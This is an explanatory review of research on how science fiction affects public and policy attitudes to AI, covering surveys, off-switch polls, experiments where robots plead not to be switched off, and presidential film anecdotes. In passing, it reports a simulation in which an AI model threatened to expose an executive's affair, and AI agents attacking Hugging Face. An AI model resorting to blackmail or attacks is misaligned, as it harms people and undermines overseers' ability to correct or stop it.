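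The same survey asked people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Almost half gave a general answer, such as robots or computers, and 11% mentioned science fiction. *The Terminator* or Skynet came up 35 times, HAL or *2001* ten times and *Star Trek* five times. Only 56 people, about 3% of the sample, mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. People who mentioned a fictional AI supported real AI about as much as everyone else.

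The studies' methods may explain why the 11% is so much lower than the 50 out of 60 students in Budapest. The Americans typed a word or a short phrase into a box, while the Hungarians talked for at least half an hour and were asked to invent a disaster. Apparently, most people don't think of films first, but many turn to them when they have to describe an AI future in detail.

*Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) reports a later American survey, which questioned 1,035 people in December 2022 about programs that generate images. Frequent viewers of science fiction were both more favourable and more worried than people who seldom watched it. They scored 0.39 points higher on support for AI art, again on a scale from 0 to 4, and 0.21 points higher on the belief that the programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. Support and worry were almost unrelated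 in the sample, so people who supported AI art could also worry about it.

British respondents were more anxious. In *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked a representative sample of the British public about the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories about AI. Only two of the hopes, an easier life and a longer one, produced more excitement than concern. Many people also felt unable to influence how AI developed. The survey shows how people react to ideas common in fiction, but it doesn't show that they learned those ideas from fiction or that watching it made them anxious.

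Nader and colleagues (2022) came closer to finding a direct link in a nationwide American survey with 1,222 responses. People's beliefs about AI in entertainment were related to their beliefs about real AI. The relationship was statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be small. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who already expects robots to have feelings will probably find an emotional robot in a film more believable.

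### Why the findings point in different directions

These studies variously measure support for AI, anxiety about it, belief that a disaster is likely and the ability to picture one, all of which can vary separately. Cultivation researchers distinguish media's effects on people's estimates of what the world is like from its effects on their attitudes, which they call second-order cultivation. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies cultivation theory to AI that could match people at most mental tasks. Its subtitle refers to "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways" for news and entertainment. If films mainly affect feelings and news mainly affects judgements, or the reverse, the apparent influence of fiction will depend on whether a survey asks about feelings or judgements.

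The usual question about viewing is also broad. Someone who watches science fiction every day might be watching Data save the *Enterprise* or Skynet destroy Los Angeles, and both count as the same habit. If friendly machines make some viewers hopeful and hostile ones make others afraid, the average effect can be near zero even though both groups have changed their minds. The date matters too, because Brewer and colleagues collected the data for their first study in 2020, before most people had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation.

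A correlation cannot show whether the film or the opinion came first, since worried people may seek out films about dangerous machines. If people who love technology watch more science fiction, that can also hide a real effect. Suppose these fans would score 2.8 for support without the films, while everyone else scores 2.5. If the films lower the fans' support by 0.3, both groups score 2.5 and a survey would find no link.

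Researchers can adjust for some of this. Brewer and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income, politics, religion and several other characteristics, but could not adjust for anything they had not measured, such as how anxious a person tends to be.

Questioning the same people twice is a stronger method, because it shows whose opinion changed after the viewing. However, cultivation is supposed to take years. Someone who had watched rebellious machines since childhood would already have been affected by the first interview, so an analysis of the next six months would miss that effect. The second round is therefore good evidence against a rapid effect of ordinary viewing on support for AI, but weak evidence about a slow one. Researchers can avoid the problem of who chooses to watch by assigning the material themselves, as Young and Carpenter did in a survey experiment on "killer robots".

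### Polls about control and off-switches

Americans overwhelmingly say they want a way to turn off powerful AI. The AI Policy Institute, which studies and polls on advanced AI, designed and ran a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording and results. *AI Principles* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, gives the wording and results of a poll of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. Quoted words in the table are from the questionnaires.

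| Poll | What respondents considered | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute | There is "a serious risk of losing control" as AI grows more powerful, and Congress should ensure that this is dealt with | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| AI Policy Institute | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them" | 82% | 8% | 10% |
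| Future of Life Institute | Powerful AI must have "mechanisms that allow human operators to promptly shut them down" | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| Future of Life Institute | AI must stay under human control, with "a dependable off-switch", rather than run with more independence | 77% | 11% | 12% |

The support predates the best-known incidents of the summer. The June poll ended the day before the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models, and weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The support also crosses party lines. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an analysis of the June poll, 88% of Democrats, 86% of independents and 83% of Republicans wanted the guaranteed off-switch.

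The wording makes agreement easy, though, because it mentions no drawbacks to an off-switch. Respondents did not have to consider that a hospital might lose a service when someone presses the switch, or that a hacker might press it. They had also just answered several questions that mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks and other dangers, which may have primed them to favour control. Most of the institute's other policy questions included an argument against the proposal or offered an alternative, and support for federal oversight on those questions ranged from 59% to 78%. Those questions concerned other policies, so they cannot show how far support for an off-switch would fall if people heard the case against it.

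Some of the statements also combine several ideas. Someone who thinks losing control is a serious risk but does not want Congress involved could not say so, nor could someone who wants Congress to act on a risk they consider small. The Future of Life Institute's choice between human control and independence is even harder to interpret, because the statement for control also included honest companies and people who understand what the system is doing, while the statement for independence did not rule out off-switches. The institute put its question about prompt shutdown under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", which hints at the preferred answer.

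Both polls used online panels. The AI Policy Institute's respondents had volunteered for its panel, and the poll's 4.2-point margin of error does not account for any difference between volunteers and other voters. Such a difference would matter if the result were close, but probably does not when 86% agree and 6% disagree.

The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that it did not specify a mechanism. Respondents may have pictured a red button, a licence for computer chips or a court order, which involve very different powers. Support for government intervention is also high when people consider a specific power. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 people, 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky system. This authority is a kill switch in the broad sense used in AI policy, but it need not include the ability to stop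 a system already running.

None of these questions measures whether people think an off-switch would work. Someone might demand a guaranteed switch because they believe AI companies have none, or because they assume any computer has one and think keeping it is common sense. The first person would be surprised to learn how easily a company can stop its own servers, while the second would instead be surprised that it cannot stop a stolen copy of its model.

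Other polls give indirect evidence of what people expect. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". This belief fits Tetsujin-28, the robot that obeys whoever holds its remote control, better than it fits HAL. Only 22.3% thought such systems could make the right decisions without human supervision, so the belief does not mean that people trust the machines.

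Most people also feel in charge of the technology they already have. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports a poll from 12 to 15 June in which 79% of voters said they controlled technology and 20% said it controlled them. The result was the same nearly 30 years earlier. The question covers technology in general, and a person who can put down a phone may still doubt that anyone could stop a rogue AI. But the result is a useful contrast with the poll that ended the day before this one began, in which 84% agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control.

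Fear that AI will take over the world appears to be a minority view. Guingrich and Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism* examined whether ordinary people believe this will happen, and PsyPost summarised the study in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. This is compatible with the large majorities for an off-switch, since voters can want a safeguard against something they think will probably never happen.

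The polls about control did not measure how much science fiction people watch. Brewer and colleagues did, but they did not ask respondents whether people could stop an AI system. These results therefore don't show whether viewers of films like *The Terminator* are more likely than other people to want an off-switch or to expect it to fail.

Vicsek and Pinter think that young adults have probably seen more dystopian stories than older people have. If such stories created the demand for an off-switch, young adults should be the most likely to want one. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% of voters aged 18 to 34 were in favour, compared with 86% of all voters. The younger group was also less worried about AI in general, with 41% more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of voters aged 65 and over. These results make it harder to explain support for off-switches by how many dystopian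 stories people have seen. They do not rule out an influence from fiction, because age groups differ in many other ways, including how much they use AI.

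## Experiments on films, labels and switching off robots

In an experiment, unlike a survey, researchers randomly choose who watches a film or reads a text, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the film or text. Researchers have run such experiments with labels, films, short stories and articles about AI. Others have asked people to switch off a robot that pleads to stay on, much as HAL does.

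### Reminding people of "killer robots"

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, call these weapons "killer robots". Opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to frighten the public. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether the films have any effect and described the results on the politics website Good Authority.

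Carpenter and Young asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, which could prime them to think of fictional robots when asked about the weapons, and the other half answered them afterwards. They also varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots".

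Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first, though only among the most devoted fans. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting a machine decide to kill.

The greater opposition among fans is only a correlation, because Carpenter and Young did not choose who had seen the films. However, they controlled the order of the questions, so fans' stronger opposition after being reminded of the films is better evidence that thinking about them affected fans' answers. But the sample probably included few fans. If they made up a tenth of it, only about 50 would have answered the film questions first, and a difference in so small a group can easily arise by chance.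 In Good Authority, Carpenter and Young call the effect among fans strong but do not give its size.

The lack of an effect on everyone else is also weak evidence about what decades of films may have done. Opposition to the weapons was already high, so a frightening label had less room to increase it. A list of titles is a much weaker stimulus than a film, and someone who has pictured the Terminator since childhood would have that image in mind during the survey whichever questions came first. The experiment is, however, good evidence that the campaigners' label did not create the opposition.

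### Showing people a film or a story

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length science fiction films from 2012. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia makes friends with the robot that looks after him. The comparison film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine, and does not involve robots. The students rated statements about care robots on a scale from 1 to 5 after the film, and again online about 16 days later.

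| Effect of the robot film, in points on the scale | Straight afterwards | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Having a clear idea of what care robots do | +1.00 | +0.97 |
| Willingness to use one (total effect) | +0.16, not significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Willingness to use one (indirect effect) | +0.30 | +0.32 |

The film gave students a much clearer idea of what such a robot could do, and the difference lasted, but it did not make them measurably more willing to use one. The more hopeful result in Appel and colleagues' abstract comes from a three-step indirect effect. Students who saw the film had a clearer idea of the robots, those with a clearer idea felt that the robots fitted better with their lives and principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. The size of the indirect effect is the product of the strengths of the three steps, 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79,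 or 0.30.

Only the link between the film and a clearer idea of the robots was tested experimentally. The other links are correlations, and a student who already liked robots could score high on all three measures. One statement used to measure whether the robots fitted students' lives was about reluctance to imagine such robots, which is close to unwillingness to use them. The total effect was only about half the indirect one, so something else about the film may have put people off. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a new technology better can also make people like it less.

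The sample was too small for a firm conclusion. With 28 people in each group, a difference must be at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That would be a very large effect for one film. Late in *Robot & Frank*, the robot urges Frank to erase its memory, which contains evidence of a burglary, and he does. The questionnaire covered only the use of robots in care, so the results cannot show whether this scene changed how anyone felt about switching a robot off.

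A story may also make a robot less unsettling. Robots that look almost human often strike people as eerie. In an earlier experiment described by Appel and colleagues, Mara and Appel (2015) gave some people a short story about an android and others a factual leaflet. The story's readers found the robot less eerie, apparently because it seemed more human. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film about a dangerous invention could have the opposite effect to *Robot & Frank*.

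Appel and colleagues describe experiments by Rapp and others (2014) in which people used information from a story to answer quiz questions about the real world, but did so less when the story had a fantastic setting. If the same holds on screen, viewers might learn less about computers from films about Skynet than from a realistic drama about a system failure at a bank.

Fiction can shift political attitudes too. In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to the usual assumption, they found no evidence that the stories reduced people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it.

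Those stories were not about AI, but the result is a reason not to guess a film's effect from its plot. A film in which the authorities fail to stop a machine might make viewers doubt that anyone could stop a real one, or it might make them more willing to accept drastic powers to stop one.

### Changing the wording, and reading a warning

Writers often describe AI as if it were a person who thinks and decides, and critics worry that this misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this concern on 815 Americans with no background in computer science. Most of them read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon. Hou and colleagues prepared two versions of each text. They wrote in one version of the language model text that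 nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

The human-like wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including whom people blame for harm and whether they think humans could lose control of AI. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

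The remaining 97 participants read three articles on the dangers of AI. One was about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and another described a simulation in which one of Anthropic's models threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Afterwards, these readers' average rating of AI's effect on society was 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing was 0.32 points lower. Reading a few pages can therefore change opinions within an hour, at least for a while. But readers had reason to believe these factual articles, so a thriller with the same message might have less effect.

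The results on loss of control are harder to interpret. The table gives each group's average agreement with statements that people could lose control of AI.

| What people read | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
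| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Dangers of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Agreement fell in every group, even among people who had just read about the dangers of AI, probably because Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading. One statement from before the reading was that AI systems can influence people's opinions, which is easy to accept. The later statements were more alarming, including one that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI.

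Hou and colleagues found the change among readers of the warnings inconclusive. However, these readers' agreement fell much less than the other groups' did, although everyone answered the same statements. The warnings may therefore have made people more worried about control than they would otherwise have been. Hou and colleagues did not test how the change in this group differed from the changes in the other groups.

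The statement about turning AI off is the closest these experiments come to measuring whether people expect a kill switch to work. Hou and colleagues combined it with two other statements, so their averages do not show how people answered it. But they have published the individual responses, so another researcher could compare the five groups on that statement alone. Even a clear difference would be evidence only about the effect of factual warnings, measured minutes later among paid volunteers younger than the general public.

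### Asking people to switch off a robot

Other researchers have studied what people do when they can switch a robot off. *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) takes its title from the song HAL sings while being disconnected, and its experiment recreated part of that scene. Each participant played Mastermind, a code-breaking game, for eight minutes with iCat, a small cat-like robot. The researchers warned participants in writing that switching the robot off would permanently erase its memory and personality.

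When the experimenter told participants over a walkie-talkie to switch the robot off, it begged to stay on. They had to turn a dial, and the further they turned it, the more slowly the robot spoke, until it fell silent. Nobody pressed them to go through with it, but all 38 people in the final analysis did, though they differed in how long they took.

| The robot's manner | Clever suggestions in the game | Poor suggestions in the game |
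|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 34.5 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Less agreeable | 15.3 seconds | 11.8 seconds |

Bartneck and colleagues conclude that people see a clever, agreeable robot as more alive and so hesitate to switch it off. They also urge great caution in interpreting the figures, because each average comes from only 8 or 11 people. Hesitation is also an ambiguous measure, because someone may wait just to hear what an entertaining robot will say next.

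The experiment borrows its slowing voice from HAL's disconnection in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but Bartneck and colleagues did not test whether the film contributed to participants' hesitation. Every participant heard the voice slow down, and the researchers did not compare people who knew the film with people who did not.

In Bartneck and colleagues' experiment, the robot begged every participant not to switch it off. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which the robot objected for only half the participants, so that the researchers could measure the effect of the plea. They analysed the behaviour of 85 people, nearly all students, who each spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao. It helped them plan a week and asked them questions such as whether they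 preferred pizza or pasta. It joked and talked about itself with some people and kept strictly to the task with others.

The experimenter then told each participant over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For half of them, the robot cried out that it was scared and asked them not to. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left the robot on, compared with only 1 of the other 42.

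Horstmann and colleagues asked these 14 people for their reasons, and some gave more than one. Eight felt sorry for the robot, which had told them it was afraid of the dark. Six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had left it on because the choice was theirs, two wanted to see whether it would continue the conversation, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the robot's objection. Most of the reasons involved concern for the robot, but a few, such as the fear of doing something wrong, would also apply to an unfamiliar appliance.

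The plea also slowed down the people who did switch the robot off. They waited 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds when the robot made no plea. The average wait was longest, at 14.4 seconds, when the plea followed a task-focused conversation, and only 6.2 seconds when it followed a friendly one. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that the plea confused people after a task-focused conversation because it did not fit the robot's earlier behavior.

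In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), the experimenter told each of 106 participants to switch the robot off when they had finished working with it. At the end, the robot asked them not to, and 33% left it on. People were more likely to do as the robot asked if they had more positive attitudes to robots or if the request made them tense or uncomfortable. Participants who had been in charge of the robot during the task refused its request faster.

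| Experiment | What the experimenter said | Did the robot object? | People who left it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Switch it off (said at that moment) | Yes | 0 of 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | You may switch it off | Yes | 13 of 43 (30%) |
| Horstmann and colleagues | You may switch it off | No | 1 of 42 (2%) |
| Őrsi and colleagues | Switch it off (said at the start) | Yes | 33% of 106 |

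A human order at the moment of decision may be enough to overcome most people's reluctance. Horstmann and colleagues cite two other experiments that fit this explanation. In one, every participant obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer. In the other, a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, every participant gave a robot what they believed was the maximum electric shock. But the experiments in the table also differed in their robots, tasks and countries, so the comparison is only suggestive.

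People can find a shutdown upsetting even if the robot doesn't speak or look human. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm appeared to watch them. The students then pressed a switch to turn it off. For half of them, all the motors stopped at once and the arm collapsed, as such robots normally do. For the others, the arm slowly folded itself up before shutting down.

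Of the 20 students who saw the collapse, 17 described it in negative terms, often as a death, compared with 3 of the 20 who saw the arm fold. Most of the second group said the arm had gone to sleep or returned to its place. These were immediate reactions in an interview, and some students may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Still, the contrast is large given that only the last few seconds differed.

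### What the switch experiments say about fiction

These experiments measure people's reluctance to switch off a robot, but they do not test whether fiction causes that reluctance, because the researchers varied the robot's behaviour and not what participants had watched or read beforehand. The switch worked whenever someone used it properly, so participants learned nothing about a machine that cannot be stopped.

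Horstmann and colleagues explain the reluctance by the "media equation", a theory that people automatically respond to machines as they would to other people if the machines show a few social signs, such as speech. If the theory is right, people can feel uneasy when a robot begs even if they have never heard of HAL. The robot arm experiment supports this explanation, since the arm's movements alone led students to talk about death. But people might also call a collapse a death because they learned to from films, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

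If fiction does affect how people use a switch, it could make them either more or less willing to turn a robot off. In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, people with very negative attitudes to robots took about the same time to switch the robot off whether or not it objected. Őrsi and colleagues describe an experiment by Spatola (2019) in which people who believed that mind and body are separate were more likely to dislike robots and to switch off one that protested. A film like *The Terminator* could therefore make viewers more willing to use the switch by making them dislike robots, while the episodes about Data could make them less willing. Researchers could test this fairly simply by showing people "The Measure of a Man", a rebellion story or an unrelated programme, then repeating Horstmann and colleagues' procedure.

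The results might not apply to the people who would have to stop a real AI system. A student alone with Nao can see its face and hear it plead, while an engineer who revokes an agent's passwords from a control panel may never talk to it. A plea is more likely to matter with a chatbot that someone has talked to for months, but ten minutes with a borrowed robot doesn't closely reproduce that relationship.

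### How to test whether a failed switch changes beliefs

None of these experiments showed people a kill switch that fails and then measured whether they were less confident that someone could stop a real AI system, which is the most important question for the claim about films. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose a general method that would suit this question, in which researchers simulate a future technology, assign people to different versions of that future, and measure how their attitudes and behaviour differ. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge serious doubts about whether such results would hold outside the experiment, and suggest that researchers may need unusually immersive simulations.

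A fair test would need two versions of the same story that differ only in whether the switch works. Comparing *The Terminator* with a romantic comedy would not isolate the switch's effect, because the films also differ in violence and much else. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) used a similar approach with written descriptions. Participants read one of two matched sets of facts about an AI called Corion. The sets differed in how independent Corion was in one experiment and in its capacity to feel in another. Participants then answered questions about harm and about how cautious people should be with AI.

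The test would also have to ask about beliefs directly, because a danger can feel closer without changing what people think. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people wrote personalised scenarios about policy risks with an AI. This made the risks feel closer than other texts did, including among people with unfavourable views of AI. The effect on attitudes was less consistent. In the first study, there was no clear difference from reading a vignette, while in the second the difference was about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations.

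For kill switches, researchers could ask whether a company could stop a model on its own servers, whether it could stop a stolen copy, and whether the government should have the power to order a shutdown. Someone who sees the switch fail might grow more doubtful that a stolen copy could be stopped and still correctly believe that the company controls its own servers, which would be a more accurate view rather than an unrealistic fear. Another viewer might keep the same beliefs but demand a better switch, and a third might dismiss the problem as something from a film, as Vicsek and Pinter suggest some people do.

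Such an experiment would need far more people than the film and robot studies had. Researchers would need about 400 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small but plausible for a single story. They would also have to question participants again weeks later to see whether the effect lasted. Even then, they would be measuring only the effect of one more story on people who have probably known about HAL or Skynet for years.

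## How officials, campaigners and journalists have used the films

Experiments measure a film's average effect on ordinary viewers, but a film could also change policy by influencing one powerful viewer. The usual examples are two American presidents. To credit the film, we need a record of the president's reaction and a later decision that nobody was already about to make. The decision should also concern the danger in the film, because an official who watches a story about an uncontrollable computer may act on some other part of the plot.

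### Reagan and *WarGames*

President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *War Games, the film that inspired Reagan to take cybersecurity seriously*. Kaplan (2016) reports in the New York Times article *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* that Reagan summarised the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. According to MEL Magazine, nobody else in the room had seen the film, and the officials were trying not to smirk.

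Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". Several government agencies then exchanged memos and carried out studies. Fifteen months after his question, in September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of the government's telecommunications and computers.

*WarGames* is the best-documented case of a film influencing policy, but most of the retellings depend on one writer, Kaplan. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls it one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington. That article cites Kaplan, as do The War Zone and /Film's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie*. Still, his account is specific, with a question to a named general, an answer and a series of documents that ends in a presidential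 directive.

Specialists already knew about the problem. /Film notes that an engineer, Willis Ware, had been worrying about computer security for more than a decade. The screenwriters had consulted him while researching the script, so the film in effect carried an expert's warning to a president. It got Reagan's attention and probably influenced the timing of the directive, but officials worked out the policy.

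BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller* credits *WarGames* with influencing Reagan's directive, which it describes as evolving into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It also reports that legislators watched clips of the film at congressional hearings. The clips are good evidence that the film helped legislators picture a break-in. The evidence linking the film to the Act is weaker, because Congress had other reasons to pass it in 1986. In the summer of 1983, for example, the news widely covered a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into dozens of real computers.

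Reagan also asked only about the break-in, not about the computer that the generals cannot safely unplug. The directive dealt with keeping intruders out, and nothing in Kaplan's account suggests that anyone reconsidered how to switch off a military computer.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The second case is more recent and much weaker. *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* opened in July 2023 and introduced the Entity, a rogue AI that returns in the 2025 sequel. In the first film's opening minutes, the Entity sinks a submarine and kills the crew. President Biden watched the film at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed.

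Reed told the story to the Associated Press, and *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported it on 30 October, the day Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

Biden was already concerned about AI before the film opened. In June he met civil society advocates in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed. His science advisers discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more. The order built on voluntary safety commitments that the White House had obtained from the large AI companies. Reed also described Biden's reaction to fake images of himself and his dog, and to software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien report that fake images and sounds led Biden to make labelling AI-generated material a priority.

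The measures they list include sharing safety test results with the government, labelling AI-generated content, and protecting privacy and civil rights. None is a way to switch off a rogue AI. The Entity also manipulates digital information, so the film may have strengthened Biden's worry about fakes, but Reed did not mention any question, memo or change to the draft that came from watching it.

Other outlets made the claim stronger as they repeated it. Fortune (2023) wrote two days later that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Modern Diplomacy's *White House says 'Mission* (2023) reported that his concerns "sharpened" after he saw the film, and The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* treated the film as the start of his concern. All of them relied on one remark by Reed that sounds at least half joking. The remark shows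 that Biden saw the film and that an aide thought the story worth telling on the day of the signing.

### The campaign against "killer robots"

Critics have also accused activists of taking their fears from films. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, has faced this charge since its launch in April 2013. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter, who ran the survey experiment on "killer robots" with Kevin Young, interviewed leading advocates and observed them at important campaign events. Carpenter found that stories about killer robots had not driven the advocates, contrary to critics' assumptions, but that shared references to science fiction made it easier for rival groups to talk to each other.

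Carpenter had already told much of the campaign's history in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). In 2008, the roboticist Noel Sharkey was arguing that autonomous robots could not distinguish combatants from civilians, which the laws of war require. Journalists had been illustrating the subject with the Terminator since at least 2007. When Sharkey and other scientists asked humanitarian organisations for help, the organisations turned them down, partly because they feared people would think the problem was science fiction. By Carpenter's count, the organisations started their campaign six years after scientists first raised the alarm. If that fear did contribute to the refusals, the films delayed the campaign.

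The campaigners then adopted the name "killer robots" because they expected the comparison anyway. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, explained the choice by referring to Tyrion Lannister from *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". They used the name in press releases but used "fully autonomous weapons" in reports for governments. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham.

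In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. Carpenter, who attended, reports that no campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* in the debate. The speakers who did mention such films wanted to dismiss the campaign's case as hype. Nils Melzer, an expert from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of demonising the weapons.

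Carpenter's evidence has limits. Critics accuse the campaigners of believing in films, which gives them a reason to deny it, and the 2014 article openly defends them. The campaigners also kept less distance from fiction than the article suggests. Their coordinator, Mary Wareham, told Carpenter that the first press release had ruled out any connection with the Terminator, yet Carpenter's reference list includes a post by Wareham on the campaign's website entitled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". The campaign's legal arguments are on record and do not depend on any film, though films may have affected who listened to those arguments.

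The campaign's central demand was "meaningful human control" over each decision to attack. This is stricter than requiring a kill switch, which lets a person stop a machine that has already chosen a target.

### The Terminator in defence policy

American defence officials have used the same films to make a different point. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) quotes Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that make faster decisions than people, even if those decisions are bad. In 2016 General Paul Selva, the second most senior American officer, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" and wondered how anyone would know what was in an armed machine's mind.

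Campaigners use the Terminator to argue for banning a weapon, while Work's question was about the danger of not having one. Reynolds argues that such talk encourages an arms race, because no country wants to be the one without Terminators. The quotations support the narrower conclusion that officials found the film a quick way to explain a worry. Work was thinking about competition with China and Russia, which he could have worried about without seeing the film.

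Other officials have mentioned science fiction mainly to say that AI is now real. Lieutenant General John Shanahan told Congress that people had to believe military AI was "real and not just science fiction". He saw the association with films as an obstacle to adopting the technology.

In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, the legal scholar Claire Boine makes the broadest claim for the influence of stories on policy, calling them "central drivers" of AI law across countries. She mentions HAL 9000 and Frankenstein in her introduction, but her main example is a real event. In May 2017, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's best player of the board game Go, and two months later China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.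 American writers and officials then began to describe a new Cold War.

Boine links this way of thinking to expensive decisions, including $52 billion in subsidies for American chip factories. Even here, the causal link is uncertain, since she notes that many countries were publishing AI strategies at the time and that Canada had done so before China. But a government can use the Cold War as a guide more easily than Skynet, because it can look up what its predecessors did and copy it. Her essay is therefore better evidence that remembered events influence governments than that films do.

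### Pictures and headlines in the news

More people see the pictures above news stories than hear generals' speeches. In covering the 2014 Geneva meeting, the Wall Street Journal used a still from *RoboCop* and a headline about "Judgment Day", and Reuters used an image from *The Terminator*. Carpenter points out that editors usually choose the headlines and pictures. Writers told Carpenter that they were surprised and dismayed to see such images above their articles.

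The practice extends beyond weapons. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, describes German articles about AI illustrated with the Terminator, the Cylons of *Battlestar Galactica* and Ava, the android in *Ex Machina*. It also mentions an AI researcher who writes programs for narrow tasks but finds that people at first imagine her building robots that might take over the world. Pictures of film robots suggest that an AI has a single body that someone could shoot or unplug. They may do little to change opinions, though, since a picture is hardly a stronger reminder of the films than Carpenter and Young's questions about them, which had no significant effect on their sample as a whole.

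Interviewers use the films too. In 2023, prominent researchers signed a warning that AI could threaten humanity's existence. BBC's *AI threats* quotes a British television presenter who told one of the signatories, "I think of the Terminator, I think of Skynet", and admitted having no experience of the subject. The Center for AI Safety, the group behind the warning, cited *WALL-E*, in which people have let machines do everything for them, to illustrate a danger that would develop more slowly than a machine rebellion.

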